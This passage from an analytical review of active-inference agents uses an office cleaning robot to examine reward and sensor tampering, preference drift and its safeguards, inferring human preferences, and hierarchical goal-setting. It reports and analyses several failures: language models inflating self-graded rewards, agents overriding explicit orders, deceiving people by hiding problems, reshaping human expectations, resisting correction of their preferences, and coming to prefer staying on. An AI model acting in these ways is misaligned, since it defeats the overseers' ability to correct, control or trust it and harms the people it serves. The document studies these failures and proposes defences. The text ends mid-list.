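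They analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to its reward. For the robot, the path runs from the action to the sensor's condition, then to the reading, then to the score. Replacing reward with expected free energy doesn't change the arrows. The diagrams can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because that also depends on the numerical values.

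Gridworlds illustrate the incentive. Everitt and colleagues describe one in which the agent should push diamonds into a goal area but can see only four squares at a time. A special tile adds a fake diamond to its view, and the agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and going to the goal area. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement learners, has a tile that lets the agent replace every reward with a number of about 10¹⁶.

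The two frameworks differ here because expected free energy, with fixed tables and preferences over readings, is never below zero, so tampering can lower the score by at most the honest policy's own score. For the robot, the limit is 0.140 and the actual gain is 0.089, so a small extra penalty for covering the sensor would make it vacuum. But the operator can add a penalty only for forms of tampering that are already in the model. Without one, an agent that always chooses the policy with the lowest score will tamper for any gain.

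Using one sensor for several purposes gives some further protection. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has less reason to corrupt observations it also needs for planning. If the robot's dust sensor also detects stairs, covering it could make the robot fall. Agents with preferences over observations usually have this protection, because they plan with the same readings they are trying to bring about. An operator loses it by fitting a separate sensor just to judge the cleaning.

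In the other form of tampering, the robot would rewrite its own preference distribution. Everitt and colleagues trace the usual remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that agents judge future outcomes by their current reward function. An active-inference agent that scores every step of a plan with its present preferences already does this, so it gains nothing directly from making its future preferences easier to satisfy. It may still have a reason to prevent the operator from correcting its present ones.

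Experiments with language models suggest that the incentive can shape behaviour in practice. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and write one-sentence summaries. In the first condition, the reward came from an external measure of quality. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

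When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under external grading. The gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.92 on summaries but only 0.20 on film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer. When the grade didn't affect the reward, the gap on summaries was still about 0.55, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. Mistral inflated its grades while still getting 75 per cent of the arithmetic right, so useful work is not evidence that a model grades itself honestly.

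The result is consistent with a short proof in the same paper, which shows that if tampering always earns the full reward of 1 and honest work earns at most r, tampering earns at least 1 − r more. However, the experiment made tampering very easy. The model only had to write down a higher number and did not have to discover that a sensor could be covered. The models also learned from reward instead of planning with a preference distribution. The study therefore supports the general worry about agents that control their own measurements, but it provides little evidence about how often an active-inference agent would tamper with them.

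There seems to be no published experiment that gives an active-inference agent the chance to tamper with its own sensor, although one may exist, since the literature is spread over neuroscience, robotics and machine learning. The prediction that such an agent would tamper therefore rests on the equations. A basic test would need little more than a small grid world with a tile that fixes the sensor's reading at "clean", run once with preferences over readings and once with preferences over states. A more informative version would leave the tile's effect out of the agent's initial model and let the agent learn it.

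## Letting the agent learn its preferences from experience

In every example so far, the operator wrote the preference distribution before the robot started work, and it did not change. Some designers let the agent revise it. This can fill gaps the operator left, but it also allows preference drift, a change in the distribution that the operator did not order. The evidence is calculations and a few simulations in very small worlds, mainly a frozen lake of nine squares.

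### Why designers leave preferences open

No operator can list every outcome that matters in an office, and some turn out to matter only after the robot starts work. In *Active Inference*, Noor Sajid and three co-authors give further reasons for learning preferences. The right preferences may change over time, and the designer may know too little about the domain or be unable to tell different types of outcome apart.

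Murray-Smith and colleagues make a similar case for interfaces. They argue that designers are too constrained if they must decide everything in advance, without knowing the user or the task, and that data from an earlier version of a system stop being representative once people use the new one. They would leave some adaptation until after deployment. Da Costa and colleagues' formulation also allows for this, because its preferences depend on data and the agent can infer them over time.

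### Counting outcomes

The usual method is the one that agents use to learn their model tables. The designer gives the preferences a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions and has one positive number for each outcome. *Demonstrating the Continual Learning Capabilities and Practical Application of Discrete-Time Active Inference* (2024) describes these numbers as prior counts that encode the agent's confidence before it has seen any data. The preference for an outcome is its share of the total:

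P(o) = count of o / total of all counts

Each time the agent observes an outcome, it adds 1 to that outcome's count.

Suppose the cleaning robot has a perfect sensor and starts with counts of 9 for "clean" and 1 for "dirty", so its preferences are again 0.90 and 0.10. Someone spills ink on a carpet. The robot cannot remove the stain, and it reads "dirty" 20 times before the operator replaces the carpet. The counts are now 9 and 21, and the preferences 0.30 and 0.70. When ordinary dust settles on the new carpet, vacuuming scores 1.20 and leaving the dust scores 0.36, so the robot leaves it, even though vacuuming would certainly work. Before the spill, vacuuming would have scored 0.11 and leaving the dust 2.30.

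A robot that started with counts of 900 and 100 would have the same preferences on its first day. After the same 20 readings, its preferences would be 0.88 and 0.12, and it would still vacuum. The ratio of the starting counts represents what the operator wants, and scaling both counts up increases the amount of experience needed to override it.

The rule does not distinguish between outcomes the robot caused and outcomes it could not prevent. It also counts readings rather than events, so one spill that nobody cleans up for weeks counts as much as 20 separate spills.

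### How failure becomes the goal

Once the robot prefers "dirty", it leaves dirty floors alone, and each one adds another "dirty" reading to the counts. The robot's own choices now continue the shift that the ink started, and after ten more rooms the preference for "clean" is down to 0.23.

Drift can do harm well before the preferences reverse. Suppose a worn brush cleans a dirty floor only 40 per cent of the time, and the robot starts again from 9 and 1. After ten rooms, with four successes and six failures, the counts are 13 and 7, so it still prefers "clean" by 0.65 to 0.35. The operator now offers a new brush that works 90 per cent of the time. The scores are

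worn brush: 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.65) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.35) = 0.129

new brush: 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.65) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.35) = 0.168

The robot keeps the worn brush. On its first day it would have taken the new one, which scored 0 against 0.751 for the worn one. The robot's preferred proportions are moving towards those it already achieves, which lowers the risk of carrying on as before. Given enough time, it would come to treat almost any steady level of performance as ideal. A utility maximiser with the same learned preferences would go on choosing the new brush for longer, until the preference for "clean" fell below 0.5, which takes about 40 rooms at this success rate.

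The same counting could apply to whether the robot is switched on. A robot that mostly observes itself running may come to prefer running, which would affect how easily people can stop it.

### Agents that came to prefer holes

Sajid and her co-authors tested preference learning on a three-by-three frozen lake. The agent starts in a corner. One of two squares contains a Frisbee and the other a hole, and the agent does not know at first which is which. An episode lasts up to 15 moves, and an agent that reaches either square cannot leave it. The agent scored 99.9 out of 100 on average when its preferences for the Frisbee and against the hole were written in advance and the Frisbee and hole stayed in the same squares.

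The researchers then removed the written preferences. Agents that could learn only how states produce observations explored the lake efficiently, covering new ground before returning to old. The researchers then held that mapping constant and let the agents learn preferences instead, starting with a count of 1 for every outcome. They simulated this set-up ten times, for two kinds of outcome. An agent that fell into the hole early, and then repeatedly, came to prefer holes, while one that kept finding the Frisbee came to prefer Frisbees.

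A simplified version shows why early luck matters so much. Suppose the agent has two policies, one certain to end in the hole and the other at the Frisbee, and draws its choice from the softmax. Each policy's score is the negative logarithm of its preferred probability, so the choice rule becomes

probability of an outcome ∝ (its count)^γ

At a precision γ of 1, the learning process is equivalent to Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The proportions eventually settle at values that depend on chance. If the counts start at 1 and 1, every final proportion is equally likely. At precision 4, a single fall that takes the counts to 1 and 2 raises the chance of choosing the hole next time from 50 to 94 per cent.

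Starting the agent with written preferences makes it much less likely to end up preferring the hole. With initial counts of 9 for the Frisbee and 1 for the hole, and a precision of 1, the chance of this is about 1 in 500. This protection depends on the agent controlling its outcomes, and the robot with the ink stain did not control its own.

In a third experiment, also with ten simulations, the agent learned both the observation table and its preferences. At first this made every square worth visiting, but after five trials the agent went straight to the hole. The paper's account is not quite consistent, because it also describes the preferences learned in this set-up as favouring safe ice for three steps and then the goal.

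Sajid and her co-authors consider hole-seeking consistent behaviour rather than a malfunction. They concede that when the task has a reward fixed in advance, "it is clearly undesirable for agents to develop ulterior motives". They present the simulations as an illustration, so the results don't show how often a working agent would go wrong. All the preference learners started with flat counts and no instructions. The experiment therefore shows that chance can set preferences an operator left unspecified, but only the arithmetic supports the claim that learning can erode preferences an operator did specify.

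### Later work on learned preferences

Sajid and others then developed Pepper, which Murray-Smith and colleagues describe as a way for agents to develop preferences and act on them without a reward signal. Sajid's group tested it on the frozen lake and in a simple three-dimensional world. The agents formed confident preferences and acted to satisfy them when the world stayed constant, but remained unsure what they preferred and continued to explore when it kept changing. A later chapter, *Active inference, preference learning and adaptive behaviour*, reports the same contrast on a modified frozen lake, with agents whose model of the environment was fixed.

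The chapter presents this as a sensible way to adapt, which it may be for an animal. For an operator, though, a confident learned preference is evidence of stable surroundings, and a robot in a stable but badly run office could become very confident in the wrong preferences. In a busy building, a robot's preferences might never settle enough for anyone to predict its behaviour.

*On efficient computation in active inference* (Paul, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) takes a more limited approach. The designer specifies only a final goal state, and the agent learns the rest of the preference distribution using a rule adapted from Z-learning, a control-theory method. In grid worlds, this meant the designer did not have to write preferences for each step, which was what made goal shaping laborious. The approach also seems less prone to drift, because the designer still chooses the goal and the agent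 learns only the preferences that lead to it.

*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) examines how changing preferences affect what an agent learns. It simulates an agent with needs such as hunger and thirst, whose preferences shift according to a rule rather than by counting. The formula by which the agent learns about its body does not include preferences, but they still changed what it learned, because an agent set on relieving one need visits fewer bodily states and its beliefs about the others stay close to their starting values. The shift seemed to overcommit the agent to one need, which helped when the agent was failing and did harm when it was coping. A robot that has stopped vacuuming would have a similar problem, since it would no longer gather evidence about whether vacuuming works.

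Dirichlet learning of preferences has had less attention since Pepper than one might expect. In 2025, Torresan and colleagues left it to future work. No published test of safeguards against drift seems to exist, so what follows relies on calculation.

### Limiting the drift

An operator can freeze the preferences and let the agent keep learning its model tables, because the software keeps separate counts for each. Other safeguards allow some preference learning. The table shows how each affects the preference for "clean" after the 20 "dirty" readings, and then after 20 "clean" ones, if someone else cleans the floors for a while. With forgetting, the agent reduces its old counts by 5 per cent before it adds each new observation.

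| Safeguard | At the start | After 20 "dirty" readings | After 20 further "clean" readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, counts of 9 and 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Frozen preferences | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Large counts of 900 and 100 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Counts of 9 and 1, all subject to forgetting | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Permanent counts of 9 and 1, forgetting of learned counts only | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
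| Permanent counts of 90 and 10, forgetting of learned counts only | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Large starting counts only delay the drift. The robot that starts with 900 and 100 needs 800 "dirty" readings in a row to become indifferent, while the other robot needs eight. At 100 readings a day, the first robot would become indifferent after eight days of ink. Large counts equally delay changes that the operator would welcome. Adding 0.01 to a count for each observation, instead of 1, has the same effect as multiplying the starting counts by 100, so an operator who checks only the starting counts can misjudge how fast the agent will drift.

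Forgetting is the usual remedy when an agent's beliefs become too fixed. *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025) points out that accumulated counts entrench beliefs and make the agent less flexible, unless the designer makes the counts decay. When the counts encode preferences, though, forgetting can make things worse. If the robot forgets everything at the same rate, it also forgets what the operator wrote, and its preference for "clean" falls to 0.20, lower than with no safeguard. Large starting counts don't prevent this, because after 100 "dirty" readings, counts of 900 for "clean" and 100 for "dirty" have become roughly 5 and 20.

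It is better to keep the operator's counts permanently and let only the learned ones fade. The learned counts can then never add up to more than 1 divided by the forgetting rate, which is 20 here, so the preference for an outcome cannot fall below

operator's count / (operator's total + 20)

This floor is 0.30 with permanent counts of 9 and 1, and 0.75 with counts of 90 and 10. The drawback is that a lasting change in circumstances can never move the preferences past the floor, however much evidence there is for it.

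Some outcomes may be too serious to leave to counting. The operator can fix the preferred probability of a torn carpet at, say, 0.0009 and let the robot learn only how to divide the rest among the other outcomes. This protection is incomplete because the robot's choices depend on the relative sizes of the preferred probabilities. If the preferred probability of a clean floor drifts from 0.875 down to 0.10, it falls from nearly 1,000 times that of a torn carpet to a little over 100 times.

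A limit outside the preference distribution would avoid this drift. *Chance-Constrained Active Inference* (van de Laar, Şenöz and colleagues, 2021) replaces some of the agent's goal beliefs with constraints that the agent may violate only with a chosen, typically small, probability. The paper proposes these constraints as a way to drive behaviour, so using them to prevent drift is an extrapolation. However, a cap of one in 10,000 on the predicted chance of tearing a carpet would not change as the counts did.

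Both kinds of protection require the operator to specify the outcome beforehand, but the agent was left to learn its preferences because outcomes are hard to specify. Prohibitions also need to be paired with a preference for some outcome. On the frozen lake, agents with a preference against the hole but none for the Frisbee avoided both squares where the hole might be and wandered until their 15 moves ran out.

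The operator can also save the original distribution and periodically compare the current one with it. For the robot with small counts, the KL divergence from the original is 0.092 after two "dirty" readings and 0.164 after three. An alarm set at 0.1 would go off at the third reading, before the robot stops vacuuming at the ninth. The comparison has to be with the original because a slow drift can change the distribution very little from one week to the next.

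The divergence can also stay small when the preference for a rare outcome changes a lot. If the preferred probability of a torn carpet rises tenfold, from 0.0009 to 0.009, and the rest shrink in proportion, the divergence is only 0.013. The operator should therefore also check the ratio of new to old probability for each outcome. Watching the robot is a poor substitute for reading the counts. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* found that changed preferences and changed sensitivity to bodily signals could produce the same survival, so behaviour alone did not show which had changed.

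### What frozen preferences cost

Freezing the preferences seems right for a torn carpet, but it causes problems when operators change their minds. Suppose the office starts holding evening classes, and the operator now prefers a dusty room to a noisy one until ten o'clock. A robot with frozen preferences will vacuum during every class until somebody finds and edits the table that stores its preferences, and the person who bought the robot may not know that the table exists.

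Counting outcomes would not necessarily help, because the robot learns to prefer what happens often, whether or not the operator wants it. If the teacher shuts the robot in the dusty room next door every evening to teach it about noise, it will collect "dirty" readings and learn to prefer dirt. Learning works better if people control which outcomes are counted. An operator could let the robot count only during a supervised period when the floors are as they should be, then freeze the learned preferences. Shin and colleagues take the preferences from expert demonstrations, which at least show someone succeeding. Inferring what a person wants goes a step further.

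The agent doesn't have to relearn its preferences when the operator can foresee a change. The operator can write one preference distribution for ordinary evenings and another for class nights, and add a hidden state to the model that represents which one applies. Murray-Smith and colleagues mention a simple case, an agent in a pointing task whose preferences move to a new target once the user has selected one.

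The frozen lake experiment offers some indirect support. The Frisbee and the hole swapped places five times in 500 episodes. A Bayesian reinforcement learner, which had to unlearn its accumulated counts, did badly for about 40 episodes after the first swap and took longer to recover after each later one. The active-inference agent had a hidden state for which square held the Frisbee, and it recovered after a single episode. The reinforcement learner's average score was 64, and the active-inference agent's was 99. The researchers acknowledge that a reinforcement learner with the same kind of hidden state might have done as well. The test also moved the Frisbee while the agent's preferences stayed the same. The robot would also need some way to tell which evening it was, such as a timetable or a switch by the door.

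## Inferring preferences from people

A robot that switches between distributions on class nights still depends on an operator to write them. It could instead infer what the people around it want. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues propose this in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*. Their agent learns a person's model of the world and acts to bring about the outcomes preferred in that model. The proposal is a mathematical sketch with no implementation. The evidence on it is mostly theorems and calculation, with small simulations of related ideas.

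### Well-being as model evidence

Active inference describes people in the same terms as robots. A person has a generative model, and that model contains the person's preferences, so an agent that learned the model would also know what the person wants. Da Costa and colleagues define

well-being = ln P(d) = −harm

Here d is the data the person has taken in, and P(d), known as the model evidence, is the probability that the person's own model gives to those data. Harm is therefore the same quantity as surprise. In practice an agent would calculate a bound on it.

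Suppose Marta, who works in the office, expects an hour to be quiet with probability 0.9 and noisy with probability 0.1. A quiet hour does her 0.105 units of harm and a noisy hour does her 2.30, so a robot trying to raise her well-being would vacuum somewhere else.

Da Costa and colleagues call this definition fairly established in the active-inference literature. It works for Marta because she both expects and wants quiet, but people also expect things they dislike. If the lift has broken down every Monday for a year, a working lift on Monday surprises her and so counts as harm. A defender could reply that her forecast about the lift is separate from her preference. The agent would then have to tell forecasts from preferences, but the formula does not distinguish between them.

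To learn Marta's model, the agent has to infer what she sees, watch what she does, and work out which model would lead to those actions. This requires an assumption about how she chooses, for example that she minimises expected free energy. The task is easier if the agent can assume that her model is like its own, but a cleaning robot has little in common with an office worker. Da Costa and colleagues compare the method to computational phenotyping in psychiatry, where researchers select the generative model that best explains a patient's choices. They acknowledge that nobody has yet built an agent of the kind they describe that can represent others whose models differ from its own.

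### Modelling people and caring about them

Da Costa and colleagues call an agent empathetic if it has beliefs about another's mental states, but they warn that it may use those beliefs to manipulate people. Something else has to make the agent care about what happens to those people.

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, tested prediction and concern separately in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent predicts its partner's move and scores its own options by

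G = (1 − λ) G(self) + λ G(other)

The weight λ runs from 0, for an agent that considers only its own payoff, to 1, for one that considers only its partner's. Agents with λ at 0 mostly defected, and learning more about the partner did not change this. When both agents had a high enough λ, they kept cooperating. When the weights were very unequal, the less empathic agent exploited the more empathic one.

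An agent with λ = 0.5 that is certain its partner will defect values cooperation at 2.5, half of the partner's 5 points, and defection at 1. It therefore cooperates every round and gets nothing. A tenant who learned to act distressed at any dust could similarly exploit an office robot that weighed everyone's well-being.

In these simulations, the designers set λ by hand, and the agents chose actions based on the game's payoffs rather than on their preference distributions. The results support separating prediction from concern, but they do not test the definition of well-being as model evidence.

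### The First Law as a formula

To illustrate how an agent could be made to care, Da Costa and colleagues formalise the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must also protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two laws. Da Costa and colleagues do not offer the laws as a practical solution, and note that Asimov used them to explore how simple rules fail.

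For the First Law, they keep only one variable in the expected free energy, the harm h done to a particular person:

G(π) = KL( Q(h | π) ‖ P(h) ) + E( H( P(o | h) ) )

The two terms are the usual risk and ambiguity, applied to harm. The ambiguity term gives the agent a reason to ask how the person is doing. Da Costa and colleagues suggest a preferred distribution in which probability falls exponentially as harm rises. The risk is then a multiple of the expected harm, minus the entropy of the harm, plus a constant.

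The entropy term led the cleaning robot to choose the unreliable shampoo, and it causes a similar problem here. Suppose harm can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each extra unit divides the preferred probability by e, or about 2.72, so the preferred probabilities are 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. A policy that never harms anyone has a risk of 0.440, while a policy that produces each level of harm with its preferred probability has a risk of zero, even though it does harm on more than a third of occasions. If the ambiguity is the same, the agent chooses the harmful policy. Even if each extra unit divides the preferred probability by e^5, or about 148, the preferred rate of harm is still about one occasion in 150. An operator could avoid this by having the agent minimise expected harm, without the entropy term.

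The agent also adopts the person's planning horizon. If Marta plans only as far as the weekend, the robot has no reason to stop damp from turning into mould next month, even though she would mind the mould when it appeared. Da Costa and colleagues recognise this problem, and expect an agent that serves several people to adopt the longest horizon among them.

Serving several people requires a preferred distribution over everyone's harm. One option in the paper is to treat each person equally and independently. By this definition of harm, a person with firm expectations can suffer more than a flexible one. Suppose one colleague expects a quiet afternoon with probability 0.99, while five others each expect vacuuming with probability 0.7. Vacuuming adds 4.60 units of harm for the first colleague and spares the others 4.24 in total, so a robot that minimises total expected harm would not vacuum,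 even though five of the six people expect it. Da Costa and colleagues leave the choice of joint distribution open as an ethical and social question. Takahashi (2026) argues in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* that people may also build different models from the same observations, so there may be no shared model for the robot to adopt.

### Obedience as a learned preference

The agent is supposed to learn Asimov's Second and Third Laws from the First. Da Costa and colleagues put the other variables back into the formula with flat preferences and let experience change them. A robot that disobeys people surprises them, which counts as harm here, so the robot should learn to obey. It should also learn to keep itself working, because a broken robot cannot prevent harm.

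They expect the flat preferences to leave the agent's behaviour largely unchanged at first. But an agent with flat preferences still favours variety, as the robot with the microphone showed, so it might start leaving chairs in random places.

A robot that learns obedience in this way will still disobey an order if it expects obeying to do more harm. Suppose Marta expects the robot to follow 19 orders out of 20. Ignoring an order then does her 2.94 units more harm than following it. She tells the robot to leave the remains of her lunch on the table, and the robot predicts that they may attract ants. She expects to see ants one day in 50, so a day with ants does her 3.89 units more harm than a day without. A robot that minimises expected harm will clear the table against her orders if it thinks a day of ants is more than 76 per cent likely. If the ants would stay for three days, the threshold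 falls to 25 per cent.

Each ignored order also weakens the robot's incentive to obey the next one. If Marta learns by counting, starting from 19 orders followed and one ignored, three additional ignored orders reduce the extra harm of disobeying her from 2.94 to 1.56. With 18 additional ignored orders instead of three, the extra harm is zero, because she expects the robot to disobey as often as it obeys. The robot then has no incentive to obey, although she may want obedience as much as before.

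Da Costa and colleagues concede that their agents would do what makes people better off even when those people explicitly order otherwise and do not know that it is better for them. A benevolent agent may also deceive people, as with a white lie. Well-being depends on the data a person receives, so the robot could hide a stain under a rug instead of removing it. This resembles the earlier example of the card over the sensor, but here the robot blocks Marta's view of the floor instead of its own.

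These concessions affect all three tests of control. To predict the robot, the operator would need to know its current model of each person in the building, which would be far harder to read than a preference of 0.9 for "clean". Steering it with orders is unreliable because an order only changes the harm the robot expects from disobeying. A command to stop would work the same way if the robot received it as an order. The off-switch game is a simple model of that case, in which the robot is unsure what a person wants.

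Da Costa and colleagues suggest that the agent's power to intervene may need limits until it understands what benefits people. This seems right, but they do not say how anyone would test that understanding. The limits would also have to be outside the agent's score, or the agent would weigh them against Marta's well-being and everything else.

### Lowering surprise by changing the person

An agent can reduce the gap between events and a person's expectations by changing the expectations. This objection rests on the definition of well-being, and no experiment has tested it on an agent of this kind. Suppose the robot has to vacuum during the day. Marta starts with counts of 9 for a quiet hour and 1 for a noisy one, so the first noisy hour counts as 2.30 units of harm. After 80 noisy hours she expects noise nine times in ten, and another counts as only 0.105. By the formula, she now hardly minds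 the noise, but she may just have given up on getting quiet.

The agent could also reduce the variety in her life without changing her expectations. Suppose it manages her calendar, and she assigns a probability of 0.7 to spending an afternoon at her desk, 0.2 to spending it with visitors and 0.1 to spending it out of the building. If her afternoons follow those proportions, the average harm is 0.80. If she spends every afternoon at her desk, the average falls to 0.36.

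Active-inference researchers could reply, as they did in the dark-room debate, that people's models predict variety, so a monotonous life would be surprising. This is true only if the model represents variety explicitly. If Marta's model treats each afternoon as independent, the most probable sequence of 20 afternoons is all 20 at her desk, with a total harm of 7.1, compared with an average of 16.0 for an ordinary mixture. The agent would therefore have to learn that she gets bored, as well as how often she does each thing.

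Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, make a related argument about AI in general. They claim that systems built to fulfil human intentions will tend to change those intentions, because this eventually becomes the simplest way to solve the optimisation problem. This could happen without the system seeking power or malfunctioning. They add that people have little psychological protection against such changes, since someone can feel in control of a decision that something else caused.

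Their simulations used agents that recommended actions and learned from the results. Although the agents were truthful and did not coerce anyone, small random biases could grow. When the agents could affect the simulated people's values, they changed those values drastically, even if their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The environments were simple and did not involve active inference, so the simulations show that the mechanism can work but not how often it would.

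Mitelut and colleagues recommend fixed limits on a system's influence over values, and a separate objective for preserving people's ability to act on their own goals. But they also want AI systems, rather than people, to do more of the judging of whether that ability is preserved. The operator would then have to rely on the agent's judgement where it most needs checking.

An operator could instead judge harm by the expectations Marta had when the robot arrived. A noisy hour would then always count as 2.30, even if she got used to the noise. But the robot would also ignore any change of mind she came to on her own, and it could still fill her afternoons with desk work.

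Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a machine that serves preferences it has inferred can be expected to override people. If a person's own choices get her 80 per cent of what she wants, and the machine could get her 95 per cent by taking over, taking over scores better. Armstrong and Mindermann define an override as an action that puts a person in a situation where their behaviour serves their original preferences badly. By this definition, failing to make someone perfectly rational is also an override, because there is no neutral starting point. The machine would have to know the person's original preferences to apply the definition.

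### What behaviour leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning infers goals from behaviour and represents them as a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

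The same ambiguity appears in active inference. Suppose Marta knows what two meeting rooms are like, and chooses the quiet one over the noisy one nine times in ten. All four explanations in the table predict exactly this rate.

| Explanation | Preference for quiet | Precision | Habit of choosing the quiet room | Room she would rather have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants quiet | 0.90 | 1 | None | Quiet |
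| She wants quiet less strongly but chooses more consistently | 0.75 | 2 | None | Quiet |
| She has no preference and follows a habit | 0.50 | Any | 0.90 | Either |
| She wants noise and systematically chooses the wrong room | 0.10 | −1 | None | Noisy |

Watching Marta for longer would not rule out the last explanation, even though it seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the ambiguity remains even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, because reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner always gives the same behaviour. They also show that, whatever a machine then does for the person, its shortfall is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function it has not ruled out.

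When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any such program has to generate the person's behaviour, and a few extra lines turn a program that does this into a degenerate explanation, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. The degenerate explanations are therefore among the simplest, and the fully reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one.

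They argue, without a full proof, that a sensible explanation is considerably more complex. It would have to include, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine.

This matters for the empathetic agent because Da Costa and colleagues want it to find the most accurate and least complex model of a person. They measure complexity differently, so the theorem does not apply directly. However, a model of Marta with both signs reversed would be just as accurate, and no more complex unless the agent's starting assumptions made it so.

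### Assumptions that help

People infer one another's wishes every day, and often agree about who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. An agent that requires precision to be positive already makes one of them, that people choose what they want more often than what they don't. That assumption rules out the last row of the table but not the row about habit.

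*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews how far assumptions about human choice can improve inferences about preferences. If the observer has the right model of how a person chooses, watching the person in several environments can reduce the remaining ambiguity. More realistic models also help, such as those in which people undervalue the distant future or dislike risk. In experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), a wrong model of human choice led to large errors in the inferred reward, and these errors shrank as the model improved. An observer can also learn the model from data, although Shah and colleagues (2019) met significant practical difficulties when they tried. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone can fully remove either the ambiguity or the errors in the model, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

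An office may be a narrow enough setting for the operator to give the robot some useful assumptions, such as that nobody wants ants, that people forget to clear up, and that a request to stop vacuuming is never a mistake. The operator would again be writing preferences, but only a few, and the robot would infer the rest.

Answering a question is also behaviour, so asking Marta what she wants helps only if the robot assumes that her answers reflect it. Even the order of the questions can change how people judge their own values.

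Another way to infer preferences is to look inside the decision process. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want his money and be judging her chances from the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code could show which explanation is right, provided that a variable named "cards" really represented the cards, but a human brain has no such labels.

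### Learning from demonstrations

Researchers have tested a simpler version of the idea, in which the agent learns its preferences from an expert at the task. For each observation, the method of Shin and colleagues learns a probability distribution over what the expert would observe next, and uses it as the agent's preference. A fixed preference for the final goal can mislead an agent that has to start by moving away from that goal. In the mountain-car problem, for example, the car must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed.

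They used 5,000 pairs of successive observations for each of three standard control tasks: the mountain car, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and swinging up a jointed pendulum (Acrobot). They averaged the results over 50 runs. On the mountain car and the pole, agents with learned preferences did better than agents with a hand-written preference. The advantage was greater on the mountain car, where the hand-written preference led to little learning. They did not make this comparison on Acrobot because there was no obvious way to write a single preference. The information term made no significant difference on any task.

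Shin and colleagues also compared their method with two established ones. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, did worse on the mountain car and the pole and needed many more episodes. They could not get it to learn Acrobot. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions, did about as well as learned preferences on the mountain car and Acrobot, and better on the pole. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were simple and that learning was unstable.

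They also claim that their method makes inverse reinforcement learning well posed, meaning it has a definite answer. The method does this by assuming that the expert wants whatever it does next, which closely resembles the degenerate explanation in which every observed action earns a reward of 1. The assumption was reasonable in these tests because the experts were trained computer agents with known rewards, not people.

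A robot that learns its preferences from a human expert could learn to prefer the expert's mistakes. Suppose it learns from a cleaner who forgets to clean the floor under the desks in one room out of ten. Its learned preference for a fully cleaned room is then 0.9, and when it plans by expected free energy, it copies the lapse for the same reason that it chose the unreliable shampoo. The operator could remove the incompletely cleaned rooms from the data, but someone would again have to decide which of the cleaner's actions were mistakes.

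An agent can score well on such a task without learning what the expert wants. Skalse and Abate point out that an inferred reward can be useful for imitation even if it is not the demonstrator's true one. That may be enough for a robot that only has to repeat the cleaner's round. The difference between the two rewards would matter when the robot met something the cleaner had never dealt with, such as a stack of papers beside a bin.

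## Passing preferences from a higher-level agent to lower-level ones

In a large building, the robot may get its preferences from another active-inference agent rather than a person, such as a scheduler that decides which rooms need cleaning. The operator instructs the scheduler and needs to know whether the robot is still working towards what the operator asked for. The evidence consists of calculations, maze simulations, theorems about games and conceptual papers.

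### How one level sets another's goal

A hierarchical active-inference agent has two or more levels, each with its own generative model. The higher level deals with broader questions and changes its goals less often. In the office, one cycle would go like this:

1. The scheduler infers the context from the robot's latest reports, for example whether an evening class is still going on.
2. It chooses a goal that suits the context, such as cleaning the meeting room.
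3. A table of probabilities translates the goal into a preference distribution over the hidden states in the robot's model, here positions on the floor plan.
4. The robot plans with this distribution as it would with one that a person had written.
5. The scheduler receives the results as observations and revises its estimate of the context.

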